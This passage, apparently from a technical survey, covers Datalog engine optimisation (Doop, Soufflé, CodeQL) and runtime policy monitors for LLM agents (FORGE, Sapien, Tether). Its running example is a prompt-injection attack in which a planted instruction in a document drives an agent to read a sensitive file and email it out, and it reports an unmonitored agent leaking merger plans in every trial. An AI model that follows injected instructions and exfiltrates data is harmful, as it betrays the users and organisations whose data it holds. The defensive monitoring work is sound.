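| Calls from different places in the code | 16.3 |
| Calls on different receiver objects | 15.2 |
| Calls from different places, and objects created in different contexts | 7.3 |
| Calls on different receiver objects, and objects created in different contexts | 6.6 |

Doop also completed analyses with two levels of context that Paddle could not handle. But the table compares two whole systems, and indexing is only one difference between them. Paddle stores relations as binary decision diagrams, and Smaragdakis and Bravenboer attribute much of the gap to Doop's use of plain tables instead. They add that with plain tables alone, some standard analyses would have been infeasible. Those analyses became practical after two rule changes removed redundant facts. Doop now analyses exceptions together with points-to facts, and it analyses class initialisers without regard to context. The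 factor of 1,000 is therefore the better measure of how much tuning helps, though the developers reported it themselves.

### Choosing the fewest indexes

Soufflé selects indexes automatically. The column order of an index determines which searches it can serve. Take a relation ToolCall(session, tool, target) and suppose that the rules search it in five ways, each with different columns already known:

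- session
- session and tool
- session, tool and target
- tool
- tool and target

An index sorted by session, then tool, then target serves the first three searches, because the known columns in each search come first in the sort order. It cannot serve a search by tool alone, since the calls of one tool are scattered across the sessions. A second index, sorted by tool, then target, then session, serves the other two searches. With one index per search, the engine would have had to update five sorted copies at every insertion.

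The searches that share an index form a chain, in which each set of known columns contains the set before it. The goal is to cover all the searches with as few chains as possible. *Automatic Index Selection for Large-Scale Datalog Computation* treats this as a matching problem. The algorithm links searches to larger ones that contain them, and makes as many links as possible. Each search can have at most one link to a larger search and one from a smaller search. Every link saves an index. In the example, the algorithm can make three links, from session to session + tool, from session + tool to all three columns, and from tool to tool + target, so the five searches need 5 − 3 = 2 indexes. One index would not be enough, because neither the search by session nor the search by tool contains the other.

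Database researchers usually treat index selection as a knapsack problem, choosing among indexes of different value within a limited budget. *Optimal On The Fly Index Selection in Polynomial Time* (Jordan, Scholz and Subotić, 2017) describes that problem as very hard. Soufflé can solve an easier one because it knows every rule in advance and covers every search with an index. *Automatic Index Selection for Large-Scale Datalog Computation* (2019) reports speedups of up to 2 times and up to 6 times less memory use than other automatic methods, with performance on a par with hand-optimised programs on leading engines.

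In the 2,000-event session, a rule that starts from the candidate searches DependsOn by its first column, and the recursive taint rule searches it by its second. Neither index can replace the other, so the monitor keeps two sorted copies of 1,999,000 pairs. A search by both columns, as in the order with three checks, doesn't need a third copy.

### Choosing a join order from a profile

Soufflé automated indexing but still left join orders largely to whoever writes the rules. Its default heuristic picks the next condition with the largest share of columns already known, ignoring the size of each relation. Once the candidate in the denial rule is known, half the columns of DependsOn have known values and none of SensitiveInput's do. The heuristic therefore picks DependsOn, and the engine reads 1,999 pairs when three checks would have been enough.

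Arch and colleagues built an optimiser that starts with a profiling run on a representative input. In that run, the engine estimates how many rows each possible lookup will return by dividing the number of rows in the relation by the number of distinct values in the known columns. For DependsOn with the first column known, that is 1,999,000 / 1,999 = 1,000. This is an average over all events, and the last event in the session has 1,999 pairs.

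The optimiser then adds up the cost of an order step by step. A step costs the number of columns in the new relation, times the number of rows so far, times the expected number of matches for each. Arch and colleagues use a method from databases, Selinger's algorithm, which finds the cheapest order for every small set of conditions and builds the larger sets from these. Applied to the denial rule with three sensitive inputs, it gives:

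| Conditions | Cheapest order | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | | 1 |
| SensitiveInput | | 3 |
| DependsOn | | 2 · 1,999,000 = 3,998,000 |
| Candidate and SensitiveInput | Candidate first | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Candidate and DependsOn | Candidate first | 1 + 2 · 1,000 = 2,001 |
| SensitiveInput and DependsOn | SensitiveInput first | 3 + 2 · 3 · 1,000 = 6,003 |
| All three | Candidate, SensitiveInput, DependsOn | 4 + 2 · 3 = 10 |

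For the last row, the algorithm extends each of the three pairs by its missing condition. It keeps the order with a total of 10, since the other two totals are 3,001 and 9,003. Ten conditions have 3,628,800 possible orders, while the algorithm's work for *n* conditions grows with *n* · 2^*n*, which is 10,240 for *n* = 10.

When a recursive rule is evaluated, the set of new facts may be huge in the first round and tiny in the hundreds that follow. Its average size over all rounds can then be large, and the optimiser would avoid starting from the new facts even though this is the best choice in nearly every round. Arch and colleagues therefore record the sizes for each round separately and add up the work each round takes.

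The evaluation compared the optimiser with the existing join orders in three applications, using a single thread and three runs of each benchmark. Experts had tuned the rules of Doop and DDisasm by hand, while the rules of VPC, Amazon's network analysis, were generated by a program and untuned.

| Application | Speedup from the optimiser | Average slowdown while profiling | Time to choose the orders |
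|---|---|---|---|
| Doop | 1.00 to 1.13 on ten programs, 2.38 on one | 2.61 | about 1.5 minutes |
| DDisasm | 0.85 to 1.35, average 1.07 | 1.18 | up to 2 minutes |
| VPC | 5.08 to 38.71, average 12.07 | 1.18 | under 1 second |

The optimiser roughly matches expert tuning and greatly improves rules that no expert has tuned. It made 6 of the 17 DDisasm benchmarks slower because some of the new join orders needed additional indexes, which the engine had to update at every insertion. An operator who writes agent policies without knowing the engine is closer to the VPC case, although VPC's rules run over far more data than a typical agent session contains.

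A join order can also be fast only on the input it was chosen for. Arch and colleagues chose orders on one program and measured them on another, for all pairs of programs. Performance was within 10 per cent of the best result for 93.1 per cent of pairs with DDisasm, but only 68.6 per cent with Doop. On the database program `hsqldb`, Doop was 3.68 to 6.10 times slower with orders chosen on other programs than with those chosen on `hsqldb` itself. Profiling on one well-chosen program, `pmd`, kept Doop within 10 per cent of the best across the benchmark.

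### Deriving only what a decision needs

Even a rule with the best join order may derive facts that nobody asks for. The taint rules label every event in a session, although a decision about one action concerns only the events that could have influenced it. The magic sets transformation rewrites the rules so that they first collect the relevant events, the "magic" set, and then derive labels only for these:

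```
Needed(a)  :- Candidate(a).
Needed(f)  :- Needed(e), DependsOn(e, f).
Tainted(e) :- Needed(e), UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- Needed(e), DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
```

Suppose a session of 2,000 events consists of ten unrelated tasks, each a chain of 200 events that begins with an untrusted input. The original rules derive 2,000 Tainted facts. If the candidate is the last event of the last task, the rewritten rules derive 200 Needed facts and 200 Tainted facts, and skip the other nine tasks.

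When each event instead depends on all the earlier ones, Needed grows to include the entire session, and the engine reads all 1,999,000 edges to compute it. If the session began with an untrusted input, the engine reads them again to spread the labels, so the transformation roughly doubles the work. A monitor that links every model message to its whole history therefore gains little from magic sets, at least within a single conversation. More selective dependency edges would help, but they again risk leaving out a real influence.

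### How CodeQL authors find a bad join order

CodeQL's compiler chooses join orders and applies magic sets where it predicts a benefit. Query authors don't write the plan, so they usually first notice a bad one when a query takes far too long. CodeQL's evaluator can log each predicate's lookups and filters, with the number of tuples, or rows, that each step produced. Authors look for a step that produced far more tuples than the predicate's final result contains. For the denial rule in its slow order, the log would show a step with 1,999,000 tuples in a predicate whose final result has one.

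One repair is to move a few conditions into a helper predicate and prevent the compiler from merging it back into the query. For the denial rule, the helper could hold the pairs of candidate and sensitive input:

```
pragma[noinline]
predicate candidatePair(Event a, Event f) {
  candidate(a) and sensitiveInput(f)
}
```

The main predicate then checks these three pairs against the dependency relation. A pragma is an instruction to the compiler that leaves the meaning of the query unchanged. `pragma[nomagic]` turns off magic sets for a predicate, which can help when the compiler has pushed a large or awkward set of values into it. `pragma[only_bind_out]` limits which way the compiler may pass values between two expressions, which rules out some join orders. After each change, the query writer runs the query again and compares the tuple counts. These are a better guide than running time because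 they hardly depend on the machine or on what else is running on it.

All of these repairs depend on the rule author understanding what the evaluator does. Smaragdakis and Bravenboer left open whether programmers will always need a way to understand and influence a Datalog program's performance. CodeQL and Soufflé both still provide one.

### Moving Doop to another engine

Doop's move from LogicBlox to Soufflé tested how far Datalog rules are independent of their engine. The codebase had several thousand rules, and *Porting Doop to Soufflé* puts the effort at about ten person-months. Some of the work concerned differences between the two dialects:

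- LogicBlox can report the type of any value during a run, while Soufflé keeps no such information. The developers added relations that record types, and rules that keep them up to date.
- LogicBlox infers the column types of most relations. Soufflé requires a declaration for each one, which meant several tens of additional declarations.
- Doop creates new values to represent calling contexts. LogicBlox needs a special constructor for them, and Soufflé uses ordinary records.
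- One preparatory step deletes facts, which Soufflé cannot do during a run. The developers had one program export its data and another read it back in.
- In LogicBlox an author can declare that a relation has only one value per key, and the engine reports violations. Soufflé had no such check, so the developers lost a useful way of catching errors.

The greater difference was that the two engines left different optimisations to the programmer. LogicBlox picks a join order each time it applies a rule, based on the current size of each relation, but the programmer manages the indexes. Soufflé manages the indexes, but at the time of the port the programmer had to set the join order. Years of tuning indexes for LogicBlox therefore had not produced the join orders that Soufflé needed.

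A fixed order was especially awkward because Doop runs the same rules at different levels of context sensitivity. One rule combines the objects that a method creates with the contexts in which the program can reach that method. Without context sensitivity, the relation of reachable methods is small and should come first. With it, the same relation can be huge, because each method appears once per context, and should come later. The developers added a small relation that lists each reachable method once:

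```
VarPointsTo(h, c, v) :- OptReachable(m), Alloc(h, v, m), Reachable(c, m).
```

Here c is the context and m is the method, and the rule omits object contexts. OptReachable is logically redundant, since Reachable already implies it, and is included only so that the engine starts from a small relation at every level of sensitivity.

Soufflé also offers `.plan` directives, which let a programmer set a different join order for each version of a recursive rule. *Porting Doop to Soufflé* calls them brittle. If a developer removes one rule, other rules may no longer be part of the same recursive cycle. The engine then generates different versions of those rules, so their directives can stop working or the rules can become slow, even though their text hasn't changed.

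The benchmarks were points-to analyses of the DaCapo programs on a 24-core machine. On a single thread, Soufflé was roughly twice as fast as LogicBlox excluding compile time, but up to 1.7 times slower including it. Soufflé ran faster with more threads, and the speedup peaked at four or eight threads, reaching 3.9 times on the program `bloat`. The figures come from single runs, and the Soufflé port did not yet support Java's reflection. The outputs also differed, since LogicBlox kept hundreds of computed relations for later queries while Soufflé exported only two.

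A later port gained less from multithreading. In *Performance optimization on Declarative Points-to Analysis using the Souffle Datalog Engine*, Zisis (2019) moved CClyzer, an analysis for C and C++, between the same two engines. Its running time fell by 95 per cent on small programs, but running larger workloads in parallel gave a further speedup of only 1.29 times on average.

These ports show why a declarative rule that runs fast on one engine may be slow on another. Datalog's definition determines which facts follow from a rule, but not how many rows an engine reads to find them. An operator who moves an agent policy to a new engine can expect the same verdicts once the dialect differences are resolved, but has to measure performance again.

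### A cost budget for agent rules

A few dozen agent rules are few enough for one person to review, so the operator doesn't need Doop's years of tuning. A single bad join order can still dominate the cost of every decision, and it may stay hidden until a session becomes long. The operator can guard against this by giving each rule a budget for the rows it reads. Suppose that the denial rule may read at most ten rows per event in the session:

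| Events in the session | Budget | Rows read, Candidate first | Rows read, DependsOn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 19 | 190 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 199 | 19,900 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 1,999 | 1,999,000 |

At 20 events, even the bad order stays within the budget. A test suite of short sample conversations would therefore miss the problem, and the rule would become slow only in production. The profiles should come from long sessions, including some with many tool results and some with many sensitive inputs, because `hsqldb` shows how badly a join order can perform on data unlike its training input. An order that suits long sessions adds almost no time to short ones, so the operator can optimise for the long ones.

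The operator can turn the budget into a test by replaying a stored long session, counting the rows that each rule reads, and failing the test if any rule exceeds its limit. The count has to include rows that the engine reads and discards. Both join orders in the example derive the same single Deny fact, so counting only results would not reveal the difference. The test should cover the whole rule set after every change, including deletions, because an edit to one rule can alter the join order or indexes of another.

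## Running a Datalog engine inside a live agent

A monitor for a live agent has to collect its facts, evaluate its rules and return a verdict while the agent waits. FORGE does this with Soufflé, and Palumbo and colleagues describe the design in enough detail to trace one tool call through it. The call traced here is v6 from the running example, in which an agent that has read a planted instruction and a sensitive file asks to send an email to an outside address.

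### The path of one tool call

FORGE attaches to existing agent software by wrapping extra code around the functions that call the language model and run the tools. One kind of wrapper records events, and another holds a tool call back until there is a verdict. FORGE also wraps `httpx` and `requests`, two common Python libraries for web requests, because a tool's own code could otherwise reach the web without a check. The email takes the following path:

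1. The wrapper intercepts `send_email` before it runs and looks up the model message that requested it. (The running example treats the message and the request as one event, v6.)
2. The recording wrapper has already added this message and its edges to the event graph.
3. The monitor waits until its policy engine has received the message and everything it depends on.
4. The monitor assembles facts about the action (the tool and its arguments), the identity behind it (the user and their roles) and the history (earlier events and their edges).
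5. The engine computes the fixpoint of the policy over these facts.
6. The fixpoint contains Deny(v6), which overrides any Allow, so the monitor blocks the email and returns an explanation to the agent.

One rule can draw on all three groups of facts. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system of five agents that assess whether a type of drug is linked to a health outcome. Its policy for fetching drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is, in simplified form:

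```
Allow(a) :- QueriesFDA(a), HasRole("fda-access"),
            RequestedBy(a, m), DependsSameAgent(m, p), Approval(p).
```

The first condition concerns the action, and the second concerns the identity. The rest require an approval in the history of the same agent session. FORGE verifies the user's certificate, login token or API key in the policy engine, outside the agent's process, so a hijacked agent can't gain the role by claiming to have it.

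FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it, provided that every relevant action passes through a wrapper and the recorded facts match what happened. Code that writes directly to a network socket violates the first condition. In the tested setup, so does harmful text in the agent's final answer, which was not a tool call and which the monitor didn't check. The guarantee also covers only the policy as written, including any mistakes in it.

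Some edges in the graph are set by convention. Nothing inside the system causes a user's message, so FORGE records it as depending on the latest message the user could see. If that earlier message was tainted, the recursive rule also taints the user's message.

### Several engines with the same history

FORGE can serve many agents at once because its policy engine is a pool of workers. Each worker is an evaluator derived from Soufflé that keeps its own copy of the event graph in memory. A separate service maintains the main graph, saves it to disk and streams every change to all the workers. The changes have increasing sequence numbers, and each worker tracks the highest number it has processed.

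Suppose events v0 to v6 arrive as updates 1 to 7. When the agent asks to send the email, the monitor sends the engine a query marked with the number 7. A worker that has processed only the first five updates has the vendor document but not v5, the contents of the sensitive file. If it answered immediately, it couldn't derive HasSecret(v6), and the email would go out. The sequence number makes it wait for updates 6 and 7 before answering.

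This only works if the recording wrapper registers an event before any other component can use it. A function that starts several tasks in parallel can break this requirement because one task may emit a message and another may act on it while the function is still running. The worker may then evaluate the policy on an incomplete graph, unless FORGE also wraps the lower-level function that emits the message. Palumbo and colleagues list this as a limitation.

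Giving each worker its own copy lets the workers evaluate queries in parallel, but it uses more memory. The 2,000-event session has 1,999,000 dependency pairs. At 8 bytes each and in two sorted copies, they take up about 32 MB per worker, or roughly 1 GB for a pool of 32.

### How fast the decisions are

Palumbo and colleagues measured the speed of FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a second language model plays the customer. They translated its airline and retail rules into Datalog policies of several dozen rules each. The speed test ran up to 32 agents at once on eight airline tasks, chosen to include bookings, changes, cancellations and refused requests.

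With 32 agents, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds at the server, including evaluating the policy, waiting for graph updates and waiting in the queue. The median was 0.72 milliseconds when measured from the agent's side. The difference comes from the wrappers, the connection to the server and competition between threads in Python.

A second test measured how many decisions per second the monitor can make under constant load. The researchers recorded 998 requests from 128 sessions and replayed them 100 times per trial, with five trials at each level of concurrency. The monitor sustained about 24,000 decisions per second. This is an upper limit, because every request ran against the same finished graph, which the workers had already loaded. The test also left out graph updates, which every worker in a live system has to process.

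The sessions were also short, averaging about eight requests each (998 requests across 128 sessions). The results show that a few dozen rules over a short conversation add almost no delay, but they provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours, and none about a policy the size of Doop.

### Where the added time comes from

Whole tasks slowed down by much more than a millisecond in some tests. The table gives mean times.

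| Test | Without FORGE | With FORGE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, airline | 67.1 s | 70.7 s | 5% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 63.8 s | 63.6 s | none |
| MALADE | 59.4 s | 67.3 s | 13% |
| Information flow, agent cleared for secret files | 5.3 s | 7.6 s | 43% |
| Information flow, agent cleared for top-secret files | 5.3 s | 7.9 s | 49% |
| Information flow, taint and secrecy rules | 5.3 s | 11.1 s | 109% |

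In their summary, Palumbo and colleagues give slightly different increases in running time, of 35 to 104 per cent for the information-flow test and about 20 per cent for MALADE. They may have calculated these from medians, which they name as their measure of running time. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, the median rose by about 6 per cent but the mean rose by 30 per cent, which suggests that a minority of runs became much slower.

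The policy checks are too fast to account for these delays. Eight checks at 0.72 milliseconds each add about 6 milliseconds to an airline task that takes over a minute. Most of the added time in the slower tests comes after a denial, when the agent receives the explanation, calls the language model again and tries something else. Each such round can take seconds.

The information-flow test shows this most clearly. An agent with access to files at four levels of secrecy had to summarise a document and email the summary. In half of the scenarios, the document contained an instruction to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. Without FORGE, the agent had only a written warning against leaking data, and it sent the plans in all five trials. It was faster partly because nothing interrupted it as it followed the attacker's instruction. With FORGE, the agent sent no plans under any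 of the three policies, and it spent extra time responding to the refusals.

In MALADE, much of the extra time went into registration, which the policy required before an agent could fetch FDA data. The agents tended to request the data without registering, so FORGE blocked the requests, and the agents then registered and tried again. Better instructions could lead agents to register first, which would avoid the blocked requests and reduce the overhead without changing the engine.

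### A history that keeps growing

An agent monitor receives facts one event at a time and must return a verdict at each tool call, so a slow rule delays the agent repeatedly. In a batch analysis such as Doop, a slow rule only lengthens a single run. Each of the monitor's verdicts is also valid only at the time it is given. A rule with `not HasApproval(a)` may deny an action, then allow the same request a minute later, after somebody has approved it.

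Each verdict takes more computation as the session grows. In the 2,000-event session, labelling the whole history at the last event takes 1,999,000 edge reads. If the monitor decides at every event and starts afresh each time, one label takes about 1.33 billion reads over the session. Doubling the session's length multiplies this total by eight. The sub-millisecond medians come from sessions in which this growth had hardly begun.

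Incremental evaluation would keep the derived facts from one decision to the next and compute only what the new events change. When v6 arrives, Tainted(v3) and HasSecret(v5) already exist, so the engine only has to follow the edges that lead to v6. Over the whole session, it would read each edge once per label, about 667 times fewer reads than starting afresh at every event. But the engine has to store all derived facts and sometimes withdraw them. FORGE's policy for a coding agent marks every edit that no security scan has covered yet. A later scan removes the mark and any conclusion that depended on it, even though the session has only gained events. This bookkeeping adds work to each update, and in a short session it may take more work than starting afresh. Palumbo and colleagues leave incremental evaluation to future work and suggest that FlowLog, a 2025 engine, might outperform Soufflé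 in long sessions.

### Calling a language model from a rule

Many of the external functions that FORGE's rules call are simple string operations, such as checking whether a shell command contains `git push`. These are fast and deterministic. By contrast, `llm_check` sends a question and a piece of text to a language model.

Palumbo and colleagues used it with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people through different channels. They split the assistant into four agents with separate memories, including a personal one and one for the user's manager. The manager's agent asks whether the user, Alex, is free this week. The personal agent's first reply mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed client pitch. A rule, simplified here, blocks it:

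```
Deny(a) :- DeliversReply(a, from, to, text),
           from = "personal", to != "personal",
           llm_check("Does this text give reasons for being unavailable?", text).
```

On the second attempt, the model receives only the rejected reply and the objection, without the private messages used to write that reply, so it can remove details but has no new ones to add. The new reply lists only when Alex is busy or free, and the monitor allows it.

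A call to a language model can easily take a second, as long as about 5,000 median decisions at the server, so the join order matters even in this tiny rule. With `llm_check` last, the engine calls the model only for replies that leave the personal agent. If it came first, the engine might call the model for every reply between any two agents. A rule that looks for confidential topics anywhere in the history takes even longer because it needs a result for every earlier message. Storing each result as a fact would limit this to one call per message.

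The outside call to a language model also makes the verdict less predictable. Datalog always gives the same result for the same facts, but the model may classify the same text differently from one run to the next, and careful wording may mislead it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that a missed detail is a privacy breach and that the error rate under attack is unknown. Where possible, they use rules about recorded events instead. Another OpenClaw rule withholds project data from a client unless the history contains a vice-president's approval, so rewording the reply cannot satisfy it.

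### Carrying probabilities through the rules

A cut-off applied to each classifier result separately can miss a risk spread over several messages, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate an upper bound for the whole run.

In the two-message example, the messages refer to a confidential company with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. Both messages may refer to it, only the first, only the second, or neither. The method finds the probabilities for these four cases that agree with the two given numbers and make at least one reference most likely. If *p* is the probability that both refer to the company, the probability that at least one does is 0.45 + 0.25 − *p*, which is largest at 0.70, when *p* is zero. A monitor that blocks everything above 0.50 would therefore block the call.

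This calculation doesn't assume that the messages are independent, which would be hard to justify for two messages from one conversation. An engineer who knows more about how they are related can add that to the calculation. If they are positively correlated, for example, *p* is at least 0.45 · 0.25, and the upper bound falls to about 0.59.

The exact calculation soon becomes too large, since 30 uncertain facts produce 2^30 cases, over a billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs, 465 in all. It never underestimates the worst-case risk, so if the estimate is below the threshold, the true risk is too, provided that the input probabilities are right. It can overestimate the risk, so the monitor may block some acceptable actions.

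The input probabilities come from tests. To estimate a redaction tool's failure rate, an engineer runs it on examples with known answers and calculates an upper confidence limit. A tool with no failures in 1,000 trials gets a limit of about 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If an agent redacts 200 documents at that failure rate and sends them all out, the probability of at least one failure is about 45 per cent if failures are independent and about 60 per cent in the worst case. A policy with a 50 per cent threshold would therefore allow the documents to go out under the independence assumption but block them under the worst-case assumption.

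Solko-Breslin and colleagues' weakest assumption is that an attacker can't influence when a tool fails, either because the tool receives only trusted input or because its makers have trained it to resist manipulation. They don't test this. A classifier that reads web pages or emails from strangers receives trusted input only if something else has already removed the hostile text. Otherwise an attacker can look for wording that the classifier misses, and the failure rate measured on ordinary examples no longer applies.

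Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested their approach on several program-analysis tasks and on two benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal, InterCode-NL2Bash and ATBench. They report that it balances security and task completion better than earlier methods and needs little computation. Somesh Jha co-wrote both this paper and the FORGE paper, so this is further work from an overlapping group and not an independent test of FORGE.

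### Regular expressions for a single task

Some recent monitors don't use Datalog. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a new policy for each task, because a general-purpose assistant's acceptable actions depend on what the user asked for. For example, the assistant should send money if the user asks it to pay a refund, but not if the user asks for a summary of the inbox. The model that writes the policy receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so instructions planted in a document can't reach it.

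The policy is a regular expression, a pattern that describes permitted sequences of tool calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it could look like this:

```
read_invoices@inv . send_money(to="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(matches_invoice))
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@inv` stores the result of the first call. `matches_invoice` is a short Python function that compares the proposed amount with the stored invoice. The policy rules out paying before reading the invoices, paying someone else and paying an invented amount. Other operators allow a choice, a repetition or two subtasks interleaved in any way. A policy can also contain a gap for the model to fill in later, for instance after the agent has fetched a to-do list the user told it to work through.

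In the running example, the user asks only for a summary of the vendor document. A Sapien policy for this task could permit a single call to `read_file` on that document. This policy would stop the agent at v4, when it tries to open the internal file, whereas the Datalog policy lets the agent read the file and blocks the email.

Tiffany and colleagues chose regular expressions because they are compact and already common in runtime monitoring. Sapien turns each one into an automaton, a set of states with permitted steps between them. After each call, it updates the current states and their stored values instead of re-evaluating the whole history. But the automaton can become large when subtasks interleave. A two-step subtask has at least three stages, so ten independent ones give at least 3^10 = 59,049 combined states.

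To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model, Sapien ruled out 93.2 to 95.2 per cent of 949 attacks on AgentDojo tasks, compared with 82.7 to 86.8 per cent for a list of permitted tools. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, the attacks used tools that the task itself needed, and Sapien ruled out 64.6 per cent of 212 attacks with one model, compared with 32.4 per cent for the tool list. With a policy, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, partly because the policy writer guessed wrongly about data it hadn't seen. For example, one policy looked for "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

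Sapien and FORGE differ mainly in who writes the policy and when. An operator can review a fixed Datalog policy before any agent runs under it. In Sapien, a model writes a policy for each task, so the system can adapt to requests that no operator foresaw, but nobody reviews the policies. Palumbo and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that a generated policy matches what the user wanted. A model could also write Datalog rules for each task, so the choice of language is a separate matter. Datalog would still be more natural for rules about influence. A Sapien pattern can check the recipient and amount of a payment exactly, but it needs a language model to judge whether an email contains more than it should.

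### Labels on files and proofs in Lean

*Tether* is designed for agents with a general shell tool, because the text of a shell command doesn't show by itself what the command will do. Tether first runs the command in a sandbox with a disposable copy of the file system. It traces the command's system calls (the requests programs make to the operating system) and holds outgoing web requests in a proxy. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the web requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

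Tether translates the system calls into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload. It also stores a security label for each file and network address, one for the agent's context, and the agent's current privileges. In the developers' example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive server list over the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload, labels the report file "sensitive" during the copy, and blocks the second upload. It doesn't label the agent's context "sensitive", because the model never read the list.

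The labels also keep the computation per decision low as the session grows, since a rule depends only on the current labels and not on the chain of events that produced them. The sandbox adds overhead, and the developers report that the tracing tool they used, `strace`, slowed their experiments considerably. The translation also has to be cautious, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having passed between them.

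The developers wrote the policy language inside Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so they can prove what a policy guarantees over action sequences of any length. For a policy of 24 rules, they proved seven properties, including that secret data never enters the context of an agent that started without any. A language model can draft the proofs, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The proofs cover the eleven abstract actions, so the guarantees still depend on translating system calls into those actions correctly. Developers can also check Datalog policies before deployment, for example for contradictory or redundant rules, but Palumbo and colleagues note that such checks can't settle every question about recursive rules.

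Stored labels keep less information than an event graph. FORGE's coding policy blocks `git push` until a security scan has covered every recent edit. It can check this because the graph records which edits came before each scan. To enforce the same rule in Tether, an edit would have to put a label on the file, and a successful scan would have to remove it. The current version of Tether has no action that lowers a label after a check, although its developers say one would be easy to add.

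## How Doop and CodeQL organise thousands of rules

Doop has more than 5,000 rules in over 45,000 lines of Datalog and is probably the largest Datalog analysis in existence, according to *Universal Scalability in Declarative Program Analysis (with Choice-Based Combination Pruning)* (Antoniadis, Tsatiris and colleagues, 2025). Avgustinov and colleagues report that Semmle's collection, the forerunner of today's CodeQL queries, had about 2,500 analyses for eight groups of programming languages in March 2016. Developers can't revise thousands of rules every time Java gains a feature or a popular library changes. Doop's developers therefore wrote one set of rules for the Java language and reuse it in every analysis. CodeQL's developers did the same for each language they support, and moved much of their knowledge of particular libraries out of the rules and into tables.

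### One core, many analyses

Any number of Datalog rules can derive facts for the same relation, so a developer can extend an analysis without editing it. Antoniadis and colleagues demonstrate this with a points-to analysis of four rules. Two of them are the rules for creating and copying objects from the introduction. The other two cover the fields of objects. The reading rule appeared in the discussion of Doop's indexes, and the writing rule looks like this:

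```
FieldPointsTo(h, b, fld) :- Store(base, fld, from),
                            VarPointsTo(b, base), VarPointsTo(h, from).
```

The original two rules don't change, but they derive more than before because the reading rule produces new VarPointsTo facts and the copying rule passes these on. Doop keeps this small analysis as its core, and Antoniadis and colleagues say that anyone who understands the four rules has some intuition for analyses with thousands of rules.

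A new rule can only add facts, unless another rule negates the relation it extends. In an agent policy, a new rule for Deny can only block more actions, but a new rule for HasApproval may allow more, because the denial rule tests for `not HasApproval(a)`. A reviewer can often tell whether a change tightens or loosens the policy by following the negations, without understanding every rule in between.

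Some of Doop's rules follow the official Java specification almost sentence by sentence. In the rules that decide whether one type can be cast to another, Smaragdakis and Bravenboer quote the specification in comments above the Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues also link rules to their source text when they use a language model to translate a written policy. Their pipeline first splits the policy into numbered requirements, and each generated rule includes its requirement's number. A program can then list any requirement or rule that has no counterpart.

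Doop's analyses differ mainly in context sensitivity. Some separate the uses of a method by the place of the call, and others by the object that receives it. The rule for passing an argument to a method is the same in both cases:

```
Assign(calleeCtx, formal, callerCtx, actual) :-
    CallGraphEdge(callerCtx, call, calleeCtx, method),
    FormalParam(i, method, formal), ActualParam(i, call, actual).
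```

The rule treats the call as an assignment from the caller's argument to the method's parameter. The two context columns pass through it as plain values. Only the rules that create a context for a new call depend on what a context consists of. *Lifting Datalog-Based Analyses to Software Product Lines* (2019) describes how a Doop user names an analysis on the command line and Doop passes the matching rules to Soufflé with the extracted facts.

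That paper also tested how well Doop separates rules from facts by extending it to analyse software product lines, which are families of programs built from one codebase with optional features. A statement may exist in only some members of a family, so each fact needs a condition specifying which members it applies to. The extension required changing about 100 lines of Doop's fact extractor to attach these conditions and adapting Soufflé to handle them, but it required no changes to Doop's rules.

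A shared core also lets developers change the behaviour of a whole analysis by editing a few places. Antoniadis and colleagues wanted to stop small parts of a program from making the number of derived facts explode. They used a Soufflé feature that keeps only one row for each combination of chosen columns. To allow up to *N* objects per variable, they added a column containing a hash of the object, reduced to *N* possible values, and kept one row for each pair of variable and hash. The change affected only a few declarations and the rules next to them, and analysis of the hardest programs ran more than 20 times faster. However, the engine discards facts arbitrarily. This is often acceptable in a bug finder, but an agent monitor that drops a Tainted fact may allow the email to be sent.

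### Components and macros

Soufflé has a construct for this kind of reuse, the component. A component is a named block of declarations and rules. It does nothing until an `.init` line makes a copy of it under a new name, and one component can inherit from another or take another as a parameter. The following sketch reduces Doop's choice of context to its simplest form:

```
.comp Contexts {
  .decl Request(call: symbol, object: symbol)
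  .decl Answer(call: symbol, object: symbol, ctx: symbol)
}
.comp ByCallSite : Contexts { Answer(c, o, c) :- Request(c, o). }
.comp ByObject   : Contexts { Answer(c, o, o) :- Request(c, o). }

.comp PointsTo<Choice> {
  .init contexts = Choice
  // the shared rules for the Java language go here
}
.init analysis = PointsTo<ByObject>
```

Whenever the shared rules find a call, they add a row to `contexts.Request` and read the new context from `contexts.Answer`. `ByCallSite` returns the call as the context, and `ByObject` returns the receiving object. The developer switches between them by changing one word in the last line. Soufflé expands all components before it generates code, so they add no overhead when the analysis runs.

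The original Doop used macros to help organise its rules. An analysis with deeper contexts might separate calls by the last two callers instead of one. Pure Datalog cannot combine two values into one, so every relation with a context would need another column, and every rule that mentions such a relation would have to change. Smaragdakis and Bravenboer wrote a macro system that lets programmers write one context in each rule and expands it to as many columns as the analysis needs.

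Soufflé doesn't need this macro. As *FormuLog* (2018) notes, it adds a type system and a form of constructor to Datalog. A pair of callers can therefore be stored in a single column as one value. But constructors, like arithmetic, remove the guarantee that evaluation ends, and a context that gained an element at every recursive call would grow forever. A fixed depth prevents this, because *n* call sites can form at most *n*² contexts of depth two.

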